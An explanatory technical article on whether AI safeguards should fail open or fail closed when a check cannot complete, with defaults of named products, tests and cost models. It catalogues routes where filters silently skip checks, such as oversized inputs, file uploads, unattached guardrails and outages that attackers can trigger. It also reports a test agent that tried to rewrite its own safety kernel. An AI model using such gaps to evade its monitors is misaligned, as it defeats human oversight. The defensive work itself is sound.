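# Fail-open and fail-closed defaults for AI safeguards when a check cannot be completed

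## What it means for a safeguard to fail open or fail closed

Many AI systems have safeguards that allow or block actions by the system, its user or its hardware, depending on the result of a check. A content filter checks the messages going to a chatbot, a monitor checks what an AI agent is about to do, and a licence check can determine whether a chip runs. Sometimes the check cannot be completed because it has crashed, lost its connection or run out of time. The safeguard *fails open* if it then allows the action and *fails closed* if it blocks it. Designers have to choose between these defaults in advance because the system usually waits only a second or two before allowing or blocking the action.

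A user asks a chatbot how much paracetamol an adult can take alongside a cold remedy. The application first sends the message to a content filter, a separate model that sorts messages into acceptable and harmful. It waits two seconds but gets no result. If the safeguard fails open, the application passes the message to the chatbot, and the user gets an answer without noticing anything. Microsoft documents this behaviour for its Azure OpenAI service. If the safeguard fails closed, the user gets an error message in reply to an ordinary health question.

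If the message had instead asked how to culture a dangerous pathogen, failing closed would block it, while failing open would let it through and leave the chatbot's own training as the only protection. The application cannot treat the two messages differently because it relied on the filter to tell them apart.

### A rule with three inputs

A check's *verdict* is the answer it returns, either allow or block. A *missing verdict* occurs when the check returns nothing, an error code, or output that the program cannot read. A safeguard is therefore a rule with three possible inputs and, in its simplest form, two outputs.

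| Result of the check | Safeguard that fails open | Safeguard that fails closed |
|---|---|---|
| Allow | Action goes ahead | Action goes ahead |
| Block | Action stops | Action stops |
| Missing verdict | Action goes ahead | Action stops |

The default is the last row and nothing else. As long as the check works, the two safeguards behave identically.

Programmers who think only about the first two rows still determine the third by how they phrase the code. "Stop if the filter returns *harmful*, otherwise continue" fails open, while "Continue if the filter returns *acceptable*, otherwise stop" fails closed. Both lines look reasonable to a reviewer, and they give the same results in every test in which the filter is running.

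*Trust Is Not a Score* (Zabolotnii, 2026) proposes a contract for AI agents that do high-risk work, with a rule that explicitly includes the third input, an unknown result. Each mandatory check, or "gate", returns 1 for a pass, 0 for a failure or ⊥ for an unknown result. The agent may act only if every applicable gate returns 1, so an unknown result blocks the action just as a failure does. To prevent anyone from bypassing a gate by calling it "not applicable", the contract counts an omitted gate as passed only if the policy records its scope and the reason for leaving it out.

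### Missing, wrong and uncertain verdicts

A missing verdict is different from a wrong one. A filter can be working normally, return a verdict quickly and with high confidence, and still approve the pathogen question. *Bounded Loops* (2026), a paper on the software that runs AI agents, gives the usual names for the rates of such errors. The false-accept rate is the share of defective items that a check passes, and the false-reject rate is the share of sound items that it refuses. Both rates are necessary because a check that rejects everything has a false-accept rate of zero but is useless.

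Suppose a filter wrongly approves 5% of the harmful messages it checks, wrongly blocks 2% of the harmless ones, and returns no verdict for 1% of all messages. Failing open lets through 5.95% of harmful messages, which is 5% of the 99% that received a verdict plus the 1% that did not, and blocks 1.98% of harmless ones. Failing closed lets through 4.95% of harmful messages and blocks 2.98% of harmless ones. Switching from open to closed therefore reduces wrongful approvals by one percentage point and increases wrongful blocks by the same amount. Retraining the filter could lower the 5% and 2% error rates, but not the 1% rate of missing verdicts. The calculation also assumes that timeouts are equally common for harmful and harmless messages, which stops being true once an attacker can cause them.

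Researchers who test filters also have to decide how to score a check that returns no verdict. *GuardReasoner* (2025) tested a model that reasons about whether a message is harmful before labelling it, and compared it with other filters, including commercial ones accessed over the internet. The commercial filters often rejected the request outright, apparently because the text to be classified was itself objectionable. The paper counted every such rejection as a verdict of "harmful". This fail-closed convention affects the scores, because each rejection counts as a correct detection if the sample was harmful and as a false alarm if it was harmless.

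Papers use "fail open" and "fail closed" differently. Zabolotnii argues that a system in which a learned model can authorise actions has no "fail-closed element" left when that model is wrong, which extends the term to cover mistaken verdicts as well as missing ones. The meaning of a "fail-open rate" therefore depends on what it counts. If it counts harmful requests that a working filter approved, it is a false-accept rate and does not measure what happens when the filter is down.

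A filter that returns a low-confidence result has still completed its check. Many filters return a score, such as a 55% probability that a message is harmful, which the application compares with a threshold. The designer may choose to send scores near the threshold to a person, and can use past data to tune which scores qualify, in a way that isn't possible for timeouts. Zabolotnii separates low confidence from an incomplete check by letting low confidence reduce what an agent is permitted to do, but never letting high confidence excuse it from a mandatory check.

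A safeguard that adds up risk scores can fail open unintentionally when a score is missing. Some systems add several weighted risk signals and block the action if the total reaches a threshold. If one signal never arrives and the program counts it as zero, the total drops and the action is more likely to pass. Such totals can be unreliable even when every signal is present. In Zabolotnii's tests on constructed coding-agent cases, the sum with the example weights admitted 56 of the 63 cases that it should have blocked. The weights were the problem, since the same rule matched the all-gates-must-pass rule on every case when tuned in hindsight.

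Failing open and failing closed are both defaults for checks that exist and that the system tries to run, so neither helps with a fault that no check covers. On a further set of cases, written by another vendor's model without access to the gates, the rule that every gate must pass admitted 35 of 79 faults because no gate checked for them.

### Choices between allowing and blocking

Designers have more than two options for the third row. The common ones are:

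- Retry: run the same check again, up to a fixed number of times.
- Backup check: put the question to a second, independent check.
- Hold for later: keep the action in a queue until a verdict arrives.
- Degraded mode: offer a reduced service in the meantime, such as a weaker model or read-only access.
- Grace period: let an earlier approval stand for a fixed time although the system cannot renew it.
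- Ask a human: pass the decision to a person with the authority to make it.

Most of these postpone the choice of default without removing it, because retries run out, queues fill up, grace periods expire and reviewers become unavailable. Zabolotnii's contract gives each action a retry budget. Once the budget is spent, the agent can only escalate to a person, defer or stop. A review that misses its deadline leads to deferral or a stop, never to automatic approval, so the scheme fails closed. A scheme that approved the action after the third unsuccessful retry would fail open after a delay.

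A backup check is useful only if it doesn't fail at the same time as the original. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) measured how often failures overlap in 18,000 missions in which one AI agent handed work to another. When both agents were copies of the same model, both failed on 90% of the missions where at least one failed. Using a different model for the second agent reduced the overlap significantly, but also switching to a different vendor made no further significant difference. These were failures at the task, so the result is relevant to checks that return a wrong verdict. The choice of vendor probably matters much more for checks that return no verdict, because two very different models in the same data centre can go down in the same outage.

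### The origin of the rule in computer security

Computer security has long had a preferred answer for the third row. *Protection and the Control of Information Sharing in Multics* (Saltzer, 1974) describes the design of Multics, an early system on which many users shared one computer. The first design principle was to base protection on permission rather than exclusion, so nobody could open a file unless a rule granted access. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) lists this as one of eight principles, calls it "fail-safe defaults", and traces it to a suggestion by E. Glaser in 1965.

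They gave two arguments for denying access by default. The first is that the designers of a large system will give some files too little thought, and a file nobody thought about is safer closed. The second is that mistakes are easier to find. A bug in a mechanism that grants permission tends to shut out somebody who should have access, and people notice that quickly, whereas a bug in a mechanism that excludes people tends to let somebody in, and ordinary use may never reveal it.

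The argument about finding mistakes applies well to AI safeguards. Users soon complain when a content filter fails closed and blocks everything, but a filter that has been failing open for a month looks the same from the outside as one that works.

But Saltzer and Schroeder were writing about rules that designers forgot or got wrong, not checks that break down in service. They deliberately left accidental component failures to the separate field of reliability. They also did not weigh the harm a refusal can do. Their own list of security violations includes stopping an authorised user from reaching information, for example by crashing the system, yet they call a mistaken refusal "a safe situation". That may have been a fair simplification for a shared computer, where a user could ask for access and wait. It is a much larger assumption for a service that people depend on from minute to minute,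 and whether it holds depends on how the losses from blocking compare with the losses from allowing.

Saltzer and Schroeder wrote that their principles serve best as warnings rather than absolute rules, so a violation is a reason for the designer to look again. Multics itself violated this principle. A user could give a whole project access to a file and then exclude a single member by name, which is the kind of selective exclusion the principle advises against. Saltzer admitted the violation in a footnote and explained that the alternative, listing every other member of the project, was too clumsy.

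### Why "fail-safe" is ambiguous

When a fire cuts the power to an electric lock on an office door, the lock can release, which lets people out but also lets thieves in, or hold, which protects the equipment and files but may trap somebody inside. "Fail-safe" can refer to either behaviour, depending on whether the speaker is thinking of people or property. In the lock trade, a "fail-safe" lock releases and a "fail-secure" lock holds. Saltzer and Schroeder's "fail-safe defaults" correspond to the lock that holds.

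A well-designed door can avoid part of the conflict by having separate defaults for entering and leaving. Cryptosmith's *Security Design Principles*, a review of the 1975 list, illustrates fail-safe defaults with an alarmed emergency exit that outsiders cannot enter through and people inside may use only in an emergency. Some AI safeguards can also have separate defaults for different actions. For example, an agent that has lost contact with its permission check could still read files but not change or delete them.

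In other cases there is no harmless way to stop. *From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland et al., 2025) gives the example of an AI agent steering a car at high speed towards an obstacle. If a safeguard blocks the agent's steering command and does nothing else, the car crashes. The paper proposes safeguards that replace a dangerous action with a safer one, but the designer must work out a recovery manoeuvre beforehand. "Fail open" and "fail closed" are more useful terms than "fail-safe" because they describe only what happens to the action, and the designer still has to show that the result is safe.

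### How current standards treat the choice

Software security catalogues mostly list failing open as a fault. MITRE's Common Weakness Enumeration is a public list of the types of flaw that make software and hardware vulnerable. Its entry *CWE-636* covers products that respond to an error by falling back to a state "less secure than other options that are available". That is broader than failing open in the strict sense, since it could also include falling back to weaker encryption or a weaker content filter. MITRE says the usual motive is to "fail functional", meaning to keep the product running and save on administration and support. It also says these design flaws rarely become public because they are hard to fix, so the published cases probably understate how common they are.

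Vulnerability reports have begun to classify flaws in AI products as failing open. Cybersecurity Help's *#VU125256 Not Failing Securely ('Failing Open') in OpenClaw* (2026) describes a flaw in the AI agent OpenClaw that let a user install an untrusted plugin even though the security scan had failed. Cybersecurity Help rates the risk as low.

In 2025, the OWASP Top Ten, a widely used ranking of web application security risks, added a category for mishandling exceptional conditions. Examples in eSecurity Planet's *OWASP Top 10 2025 Released* include systems that fail open when they should deny access, and the article recommends designing systems to fail closed. MITRE's *OWASP Top Ten 2025 Category A10:2025* lists the category's 24 weaknesses. Besides CWE-636, they include failing to check a function's return value and writing a set of conditions without a default case, which leaves the outcome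 unspecified when none of the conditions match.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is less definite in its catalogue of security controls. Control SC-24, reproduced in Open Security Architecture's *SC-24 Fail in Known State*, requires a system to fail to a known state but leaves the organisation to specify the state, the failures it applies to, and the information the system must preserve. The control's guidance mentions confidentiality, integrity and availability together, and says that a known safe state helps to prevent both injury to people and destruction of property. It does not say which to put first when one default cannot protect both, as with the lock in the fire.

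## Finding the ways a check can go missing, and testing each one

NIST's SC-24 leaves each organisation to list the failures its systems should be ready for, and a designer cannot choose a default for a failure that nobody has listed. For an AI safeguard, the simplest method is to follow one request from the user to the model and ask at each step what could keep a verdict from arriving. Much of the evidence is in status codes, the numbers with which web services report an outcome: 200 means success, 429 too many requests, and 503 that the service is unavailable. The common failures, roughly in the order in which a request meets them, are:

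| Failure | What the logs usually show | Why it may not show |
|---|---|---|
| Route the check never covered | A request in the model's log with no matching entry in the filter's log | No filter code ran, so nothing recorded a failure |
| Input too long or of an unsupported type | A "skipped" result | The application looks only for "harmful" and treats everything else as clean |
| Missing dependency, such as a library, a model or a file of rules | An import error or "model not found" | An error handler catches the problem and continues |
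| No connection | "Connection refused" or an unknown address | The warning goes to a screen that nobody watches |
| Expired certificate | A failed security handshake | The caller records only "unreachable", while the filter's own health check passes |
| Overload | Code 429 or 503 | Retries hide it, or a program in between substitutes a vaguer error |
| Timeout | A wait that ends exactly at the time limit | The filter finishes late and logs a success |
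| Unreadable answer | A parsing error | The answer carries code 200, and the program reads a missing field as "no" |
| Verdict lost after the check | A detection in the filter's log and a delivered answer in the application's log | Each log looks normal on its own |

### Routes and inputs outside the check

API7's AISIX gateway sits between applications and AI models and screens chat messages, tool calls and many other kinds of traffic. According to API7's *Guardrail Behavior*, it does not screen file uploads or downloads. Even if an operator sets every guardrail to fail closed, a file full of banned text will still pass, because the setting applies only to checks that AISIX tries to run. The usage record for the transfer has empty guardrail fields and no marker for the missing check. API7 advises customers to screen files before they reach the gateway. Batch jobs may have the same gap. AISIX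 scans the request that starts a batch job, but in OpenAI's batch interface the prompts are in a file uploaded beforehand, so the scan would probably miss them.

Operators can also create uncovered routes by accident. An AISIX guardrail covers only what the operator has attached it to. If the operator attaches it to one model and later puts that model in a routing group, requests addressed to the group reach the model without passing the guardrail. If the operator deletes a guardrail's last attachment, the guardrail still appears as enabled in the settings but is not enforced anywhere.

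Long inputs can go unchecked because most filters have a length limit. Google Cloud's filter service, Model Armor, has a limit of 10,000 tokens (word fragments) for detecting jailbreaks and harmful content, and 130,000 for sensitive data. It skips text and files above 4 MB entirely. If a filter finds nothing in a message over its token limit, it returns "EXECUTION_SKIPPED" instead of "NO_MATCH_FOUND". An application that stops only on "MATCH_FOUND" therefore fails open on long messages, even though the service is working as documented.

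Google Cloud's developer reference lists server errors and permission problems as other causes of a skipped filter, so an operator can't tell from the label alone whether a user pasted in a long report or the filter broke. *Enum InvocationResult (0.4.0)* describes a separate field that distinguishes complete success from partial and total failure. An application that continued only after complete success would fail closed in all of these cases.

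Some filters check only part of a conversation by design. Kong's gateway plugin for Model Armor checks only the user's last message by default, which Kong recommends for accuracy. Harmful text elsewhere in the conversation then reaches the model unless an earlier check caught it.

A check also goes missing when nothing calls it. cdot65's *Fail Modes Guide* documents a plugin that sends an AI agent's messages to the Prisma AIRS security scanner and fails closed by default. It also offers a mode in which the model decides whether to scan, but rejects any configuration that combines this mode with failing closed. If the model skipped the scan during an outage, no scan would fail, so the fail-closed default would not be triggered.

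### Unreachable services and unreadable answers

One product can have several defaults for different kinds of missing verdict. DefenseClaw is Cisco's safeguard for coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex. When the agent receives a prompt or tries to use a tool, a small script called a hook asks a gateway program for a verdict. According to Cisco's *Fail modes*, one setting covers unusable answers, such as malformed data or a reply without an "action" field, and another covers a gateway that the hook cannot reach or that returns a server error. Both fail open by default. Setting the first to "closed" does not change the second, so if the gateway crashes, the agent's action still goes ahead with a warning.

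Cisco separates gateway outages from nonsensical answers because they tend to have different causes. Gateways restart routinely, and Cisco considers a brief gap in inspection better than stopping a developer's work each time. A nonsensical answer probably comes from a misconfiguration that the operator should hear about. This favors failing closed on nonsensical answers, yet Cisco recommends failing open in both cases for developer laptops and build machines. It recommends failing closed in both cases only for regulated services with several customers on one system, where no inspection may be missed.

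Some DefenseClaw configuration files also contain an older fail mode setting for each agent. It defaults to "closed" but has no effect, because the hooks never read it. An operator who checks the file can therefore see "closed" listed for an agent whose hooks fail open.

The agent also limits what a safeguard can do. Cisco's *Capability Matrix* lists support for failing closed for each agent that DefenseClaw connects to. HOL's *Non-coverage contract*, a public list of gaps in a similar product, Guard, marks the adapters for the coding agents Kimi Code and Grok Build as failing open.

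Google Cloud's *Integrate Model Armor with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* says that the platform skips screening and continues if Model Armor is unreachable, has an internal error or is unavailable in the region. A crash can therefore go unnoticed, although the platform does report quota and permission errors in blocking mode. Promptfoo's *Testing Google Cloud Model Armor* says that a normal reply without a block signal does not prove that screening ran, and recommends logging skipped checks separately from clean results.

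OpenAI's Guardrails library, which adds checks to a developer's calls to a model, also continues by default when a check fails to run. According to OpenAI's *Quickstart*, the failed guardrail returns "tripwire_triggered=False", the same result as a working guardrail that finds nothing. OpenAI gives the example of an invalid model name. A typo in the name would therefore disable the check on every request until somebody corrected it, while the application appeared healthy.

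OpenAI calls this default "fail-safe", the reverse of what Saltzer and Schroeder meant by the term. The alternative, "fail-secure" mode, raises an error when a guardrail cannot run. The application can still catch that error and continue with the request, so whether the safeguard fails closed depends on the developer's error handling.

Certificates should have their own entry in the list because they expire on a known date. A service uses a certificate to prove its identity over an encrypted connection. Cisco's engineering blog gives invalid certificates as one reason Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines, may be unable to reach an external check. Restarting the filter doesn't renew an expired certificate, and if every copy of the filter uses the same one, they all become unreachable at once.

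### Logs that hide the cause

*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) documents 22 incidents over eight weeks in a personal-assistant agent. In each one, a failure lasted between 13 hours and 60 days while every automated indicator stayed green. People reading the assistant's output noticed about 70% of the failures. That share is partly due to how Wu chose the incidents, since the collection excludes failures that the tests caught.

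In one incident, an automated tool edited eight scripts but left out an import, the line that loads a library. Each script hit an error, a fail-open guard caught it, and the script skipped its new validation step, yet every test passed. In another, a provider's free quota ran out, and three programs in a row each dropped part of the explanation, so the alert that reached a person contained only "HTTP 502: Bad Gateway". Diagnostic tools can also mislead. For weeks, the operating system denied some of them access to the data they needed, and their empty output was recorded as normal.

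A verdict can also disappear after the check has returned it. Liao (2026), in *Monitor-Validity Failures*, reproduced a fault in NeMo Guardrails, a framework for adding safeguards to AI applications. A pattern detector returned a match for forbidden text, but the framework had no rule for blocking a match, so the text went through. Across 11 projects, Liao confirmed 18 faults in which evidence or a result was lost before it reached a decision, and 14 of them directly affected enforcement. These faults came from public repairs chosen partly because they were reproducible, so they don't show how common the problem is. Liao found no case in a random batch of 55 code changes.

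Better logs count missing verdicts separately. Kubernetes has one counter for checks that failed open (Cloudera's *apiserver_admission_webhook_fail_open_count metric*) and another for rejections, which labels errors separately from policy decisions (Cloudera's *apiserver_admission_webhook_rejection_count metric*). AISIX records a reason for each bypass, such as a timeout. But it labels a refusal "blocked" whether the cause was an outage or banned content, so operators have to check a separate error field to tell them apart. API7 warns that an empty bypass field doesn't prove that every byte was screened.

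Monitoring for stale rules can reveal a missing dependency before any request fails. Styra's *fail open mitigation* describes an error metric that rises above zero when a policy engine has not updated its rules within five minutes. Open Policy Agent's *Failing Closed* says that Gatekeeper, a policy tool for Kubernetes, fails open by default and relies on a later audit to find whatever got in. That can work for a badly configured server, which is still there when the audit runs, but a harmful chatbot answer will already have reached its reader.

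### What 99.9% availability means in requests

Suppose a service handles 10 million requests a day and its filter fails to return a verdict for 0.1% of them. If the safeguard fails open, it lets those 10,000 requests a day through unfiltered, and if it fails closed, it refuses them.

Requests that get no verdict are rarely spread evenly over time. A filter that is down for 0.1% of a year is down for 8.76 hours. If that happens in one outage, at 10 million requests a day, 3.65 million consecutive requests get no verdict. If the safeguard fails open, all of them go through unfiltered, and an attacker who can cause the outage can also choose when it happens.

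Now suppose each request passes through three filters in series, which fail independently and are each available 99.9% of the time. If all three fail closed, a request can get through only when all of them return a verdict, which happens 99.7% of the time (0.999³). The service then refuses about 30,000 requests a day because of missing verdicts. If all three fail open, about 30,000 requests a day miss at least one filter, but only one in a billion misses all three, or roughly one request every 100 days.

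If the filters share a data centre and always go down together, failing closed refuses only 10,000 requests a day, but failing open lets the same number past all three filters. When outages share a cause, extra filters add fewer refusals but also much less protection.

A provider's availability figure may also overstate how often a filter returns a verdict. A filter that is up all day can still skip long messages or reach its quota. An application that sends ten million requests a day averages 6,944 a minute, while Google Cloud's default quota for Model Armor is 1,200 a minute per project. The useful number is the share of requests that received a verdict, as measured by the application.

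### Switching off each dependency on purpose

A test of the default needs two marked messages, a harmless one and one that the filter is certain to block. The procedure for each failure on the list is short:

1. Send both messages with everything working, and confirm that the first passes and the second doesn't.
2. Break one dependency.
3. Send both messages again through every route, and count how many reach the model.
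4. Compare the count with the intended default. If the safeguard fails closed, neither message should arrive. If it fails open, both should arrive and the bypass counter should rise by two.
5. Restore the dependency and repeat the first step, in case the safeguard has not recovered.

Similar faults can trigger different code paths, so each needs its own test. Stopping the filter usually produces an immediate "connection refused" error, whereas silently discarding network traffic produces a timeout. For DefenseClaw, the tester would have to try both a gateway that is down and one that is running but returns invalid responses.

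The nonsense answers used in a test should include some that look successful. *Guardrails as Scapegoats* (2026) describes a fault injector that replaces the results of an AI agent's tools with empty or incomplete ones. Each fake result has a valid format and status code 200, so no program raises an error. A tester could put the same kind of injector between an application and its content filter.

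The count of unscreened requests should start from the model's log and include every request that reached the model without a matching "allow" verdict. A count based on the filter's log would miss requests sent through the AISIX file routes, because the filter never received them.

Deliberately causing failures also tests the monitoring. In the system Wu studied, 67 checks ran empty code for months and passed every time. This was discovered when somebody deliberately introduced a violation and no alarm went off. Wu also reviewed 15 incidents and concluded that the existing checks could not have fully caught any of them beforehand, whereas the checks added afterwards would at least partly block 13 from recurring. A list of known failures is therefore more useful for preventing repeats than for predicting new failures, which is a reason to keep adding to it.

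Tests need repeating after every change because software updates can reverse a default. Before version 0.11.0, AISIX let requests through when a guardrail's service was unreachable, unless the operator had set otherwise. It now blocks them. Another update made AISIX apply the fail-open setting on keyword and personal-data guardrails, which it had previously ignored. A forgotten "true" in that field now lets unreadable content through, even if no one has changed the configuration.

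When a change affects only part of a request, Liao recommends putting the marked text in that part alone, since an older check might catch it elsewhere and hide the fault. The test should confirm both that the monitor saw the text and that the block happened. Liao compared this method with simpler tests on five of the faults. Ordinary functional tests missed all five, and tests that checked only what the monitor saw missed two.

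Running a sample of the tests may not be enough. *The Unfireable Safety Kernel* (Dobrin and Chmiel, 2026) describes a program that authorises AI agents' actions. Dobrin and Chmiel moved it to another programming language and, with each code change, compared the old and new versions on a sample of the tests. When they began running the full set daily against the live system, the first run found nine differences that the sample had missed.

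### How much a clean result proves

Suppose a tester sends 300 requests while the filter is down and the safeguard blocks all of them. If each request had a probability *p* of slipping through, the probability of 300 clean results would be (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. That equals 5% when *p* is about 0.01, so the test rules out failure rates above about 1% with 95% confidence. This upper bound is approximately 3 divided by the number of clean trials, so a bound of 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean trials.

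At high volume, 1% is a weak guarantee. During the 8.76-hour outage above, it would still allow 36,500 unscreened requests.

The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent. Sending the same message 300 times to the same stopped filter is closer to one trial than to 300, because a fault that depends on the message or the route will appear every time or never. The tester should vary the route, the type and length of the message, the load and the kind of fault in proportions that resemble real use, because the bound applies only to the mix tested.

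Attacks are harder to assess. Dobrin and Chmiel let a purpose-built agent try to rewrite the safety-critical parts of its own system, and their program refused all 704 attempts. The formula would give a bound of about 0.4%, but the attempts were not a random sample of what a future attacker might do. Dobrin and Chmiel describe the result as evidence about the attack types they tested and do not claim that it is complete.

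### What a machine-checked proof adds

Unlike any number of trials, a proof can cover every input. Dobrin and Chmiel's kernel is a program that runs separately from the agent so that the agent cannot edit it. If the kernel is unreachable or its answer cannot be verified, the design denies the agent's action. An agent that cannot reach the kernel at start-up does not start.

They checked this fail-closed behaviour in two ways. First, they proved a theorem about a simplified mathematical model of the system. If the system is set to fail closed and the gate lets an action through, then the kernel has returned "allow" and no connection error has occurred. Z3, an automated theorem prover, established that no counterexample exists. It also confirmed that the model includes a fail-open setting, so an operator who selects that setting loses the guarantee.

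The second proof concerns the program code itself. It uses Kani, a tool that checks a function for all possible inputs, on the decision function of a circuit breaker. A circuit breaker stops calls to a service after repeated failures, waits for a cooling-off period, and then permits a single trial call to test whether the service has recovered. The function's three inputs are which of three states the breaker is in, whether the cooling-off period has ended, and whether a trial call is already running. The proof shows that the breaker never permits a call during the cooling-off period, or a second trial call while it is testing for recovery. There are only 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 input combinations, and an ordinary test in the same software checks all of them.

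The Kani proof doesn't show that the whole system fails closed. Once the circuit breaker allows a call to the kernel, other code handles the reply. Dobrin and Chmiel tested that code against server errors, timeouts, an unreachable kernel and forged signatures, but the proof doesn't cover it. The code that signs approvals and applies the operator's policy was also tested but not proved.

The circuit breaker proof assumes its three inputs are correct. Dobrin and Chmiel say they still need to confirm that the breaker reads the kernel's true state under heavy load, because an agent might otherwise use an overload to create a false "reachable" signal. They also trust the operator's machines and keys.

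Neither proof shows that every action passes through the gate. The build process rejects a deployment with a missing gate, and a background program looks for actions that bypassed one, but these are engineering measures that the theorem doesn't cover. The same kind of proof for AISIX's guardrails could be correct for every message they check, even though uploaded files would still go through unscreened.

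## Comparing the expected losses of allowing and blocking

To choose a safeguard's default, the designer has to estimate the losses each default would cause while the check is down. Tests and proofs can't settle this choice, because they show only which default the safeguard has.

### The basic rule

Suppose a request arrives while the filter is down. Let *p* be the share of such requests that are harmful, *H* the average harm of one that succeeds, and *C* the average cost of refusing a legitimate one. *H* and *C* must be in the same unit, such as dollars.

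If the safeguard allows the request, it loses *H* with probability *p*, so the expected loss is *pH*. If it blocks the request, it loses *C* with probability 1 − *p*, so the expected loss is (1 − *p*)*C*. Blocking is better when *pH* > (1 − *p*)*C*. Moving both terms with *p* to the left gives *p*(*C* + *H*) > *C*, so blocking is better when

*p* > *C* / (*C* + *H*).

If a successful harmful request costs 20 times as much as a refusal, the threshold is 1 in 21, or just under 5%.

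*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives the general form of this rule for classifiers whose two kinds of mistake cause different losses. Under this rule, a bank can be right to refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate.

Doctors use the same rule to decide whether to treat a patient without a firm diagnosis, but the thresholds they choose by intuition often differ from the calculated ones. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* (de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues, 2023) reviewed studies of tuberculosis. The calculated threshold for treatment was a 2–3% probability of disease, but most doctors said they would not treat below 20–50%. This may be because doctors give more weight to harm they cause by treating than to harm they allow by not treating. Designers of safeguards may have similar biases, so they should calculate the threshold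 instead of guessing it.

Blocking can have the higher expected loss even when *H* is larger than *C*. *PolicyGuard* (2026) describes a filter that stops developers from sending confidential data to coding agents, and it blocks the prompt whenever its classifier times out or returns an error. The paper's reason is that a leak is irreversible while a false alarm only inconveniences the developer. But suppose a leak is 10,000 times as harmful as an interruption and 1 prompt in 100,000 contains a secret. Blocking during an outage would then have about ten times the expected loss of allowing.

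The threshold can also differ between requests. In Elkan's card example, approving a fraudulent payment loses the whole amount, and approving a legitimate one earns 2% of it. Refusing a legitimate payment costs $20 in annoyance, and refusing a fraudulent one is worth $20 because it may prevent further fraud. The bank should therefore refuse a $50 payment if the probability of fraud is above 23%, and a $1,000 payment if it is above 4%. An AI service can set separate defaults for requests that it can tell apart without the filter, such as small and large refunds.

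### Three corrections

The basic rule assumes that the missing check is the only protection, that a blocked attacker gives up, and that a refused user does nothing worse than complain. Each assumption needs a correction:

- *r* is the share of harmful requests that other layers stop, such as the chatbot's own training. Allowing then loses only *p*(1 − *r*)*H*.
- *w* is the share of blocked attackers who succeed elsewhere, for example with another chatbot. Their harm occurs under either default, so blocking prevents only the fraction 1 − *w*.
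- *b* is the share of refused legitimate users who adopt a workaround, such as switching the filter off for good, and *B* is the later harm that each of them causes. This raises the cost of a refusal from *C* to *C* + *bB*.

Blocking is then better when

*p*(1 − *r*)(1 − *w*)*H* > (1 − *p*)(*C* + *bB*).

*w* is probably high for information that is easy to find and low for an action that only this system can take, such as paying a refund from the company's account. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar correction by subtracting the harm expected if the AI assistant did not exist. In its model, safeguards slow attackers down, so the reduction in harm depends on how much time attackers are willing to spend.

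### A worked example

Let *C* be $0.05 and *H* be $1,000, so the basic threshold is about 1 in 20,000. The table starts with *r*, *w* and *b* at zero, and each later row adds one change to those above it.

| Change | Loss per request from allowing | Loss per request from blocking | Better default |
|---|---|---|---|
| *p* is 1 in 100,000 | $0.01 | $0.05 | Allow |
| Attackers gather in the outage and *p* rises to 1 in 1,000 | $1.00 | $0.05 | Block |
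| Other layers stop 90% of harmful requests (*r* = 0.9) | $0.10 | $0.05 | Block |
| 2% of refused users adopt a workaround that later costs $5 each (*b* = 0.02, *B* = $5) | $0.10 | $0.15 | Allow |

The threshold in the last row is about 1 in 670, so the result is close. If *p* were 1 in 600, blocking would again have the lower expected loss. The value of *w* can matter as much. In the third row, if half of the blocked attackers succeeded elsewhere, blocking would prevent only $0.05 of harm per request, and the two defaults would have almost equal expected losses.

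The result is also sensitive to how the designer estimates *r*. Suppose two other layers each miss 30% of harmful requests. If they fail independently, both miss 9% of harmful requests (0.3 × 0.3), so *r* is 0.91. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) gives the formula for two layers whose failures are correlated. With a correlation of 0.5, both miss 19.5%. In the last row of the table, that would raise the expected loss from allowing to $0.195, and blocking would have the lower expected loss.

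Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked seven safeguards around two older open models. Where the data were precise enough to tell, more attacks got through the combined safeguards than the results for each safeguard alone predicted. The strongest safeguard, a model that classifies messages, cut the success rate of one attack to 3% but let 19% of another through. A designer should therefore measure *r* against more than one kind of attack, with the filter off and all the other layers running together.

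Adding layers to raise *r* also leads the system to refuse more harmless prompts, even when every check is working. Together, the seven safeguards refused 83% of harmless test prompts, compared with the 60% predicted from measuring each one separately.

### Why *p* must come from outages

If a safeguard fails open, attackers have a reason to send their requests during an outage rather than at other times, and some cause the outage themselves. Legitimate users may also leave when a service becomes unreliable, which raises the harmful share of the remaining traffic.

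An outage at Cloudflare, which filters traffic for about a fifth of all websites, shows how this could happen. Krebs on Security (2025) reported that several high-profile sites bypassed Cloudflare for about eight hours on 18 November 2025 to stay online, which amounts to failing open manually. Aaron Turner of IANS Research said that criminals already watching a site could see from public address records that its protection was gone, and would then launch new attacks. He was making an inference, not reporting a count of attacks. One company he worked with saw a huge increase in logged traffic but had not yet worked out how much of it was malicious.

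To measure *p*, an operator can save the unscreened requests, run them through the filter once it recovers, and have people check at least a sample of the flagged ones. The filter from the first section catches 95% of harmful messages and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones. If 1,000 out of a million requests are harmful, it flags 950 of those and about 20,000 harmless ones. Counting every flagged request as harmful would therefore make *p* look about 21 times its true value.

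The operator also needs a reliable list of what went through. Shaw (2026), in *No Decision Without a Record*, tested a permission service for AI agents that can let an action run when no decision arrives. The service first saves a "gap marker" to record that the action ran without a decision, so the operator can review it later. When the service was slow, it recorded 65 actions twice, so the operator has to remove duplicates before calculating a rate.

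The rule uses the value of *p* that would occur if the safeguard failed open. Outages in which it failed closed are a poor source for *p*, because attackers gain little from sending requests that the system refuses. *H* may change as well, for instance if the attackers who watch for outages are more skilled than the rest. *The threshold model revisited* extends the medical version of the rule to cases where probability and stakes depend on each other. For a safeguard, the simplest solution is to estimate *p* and *H* from the same outages.

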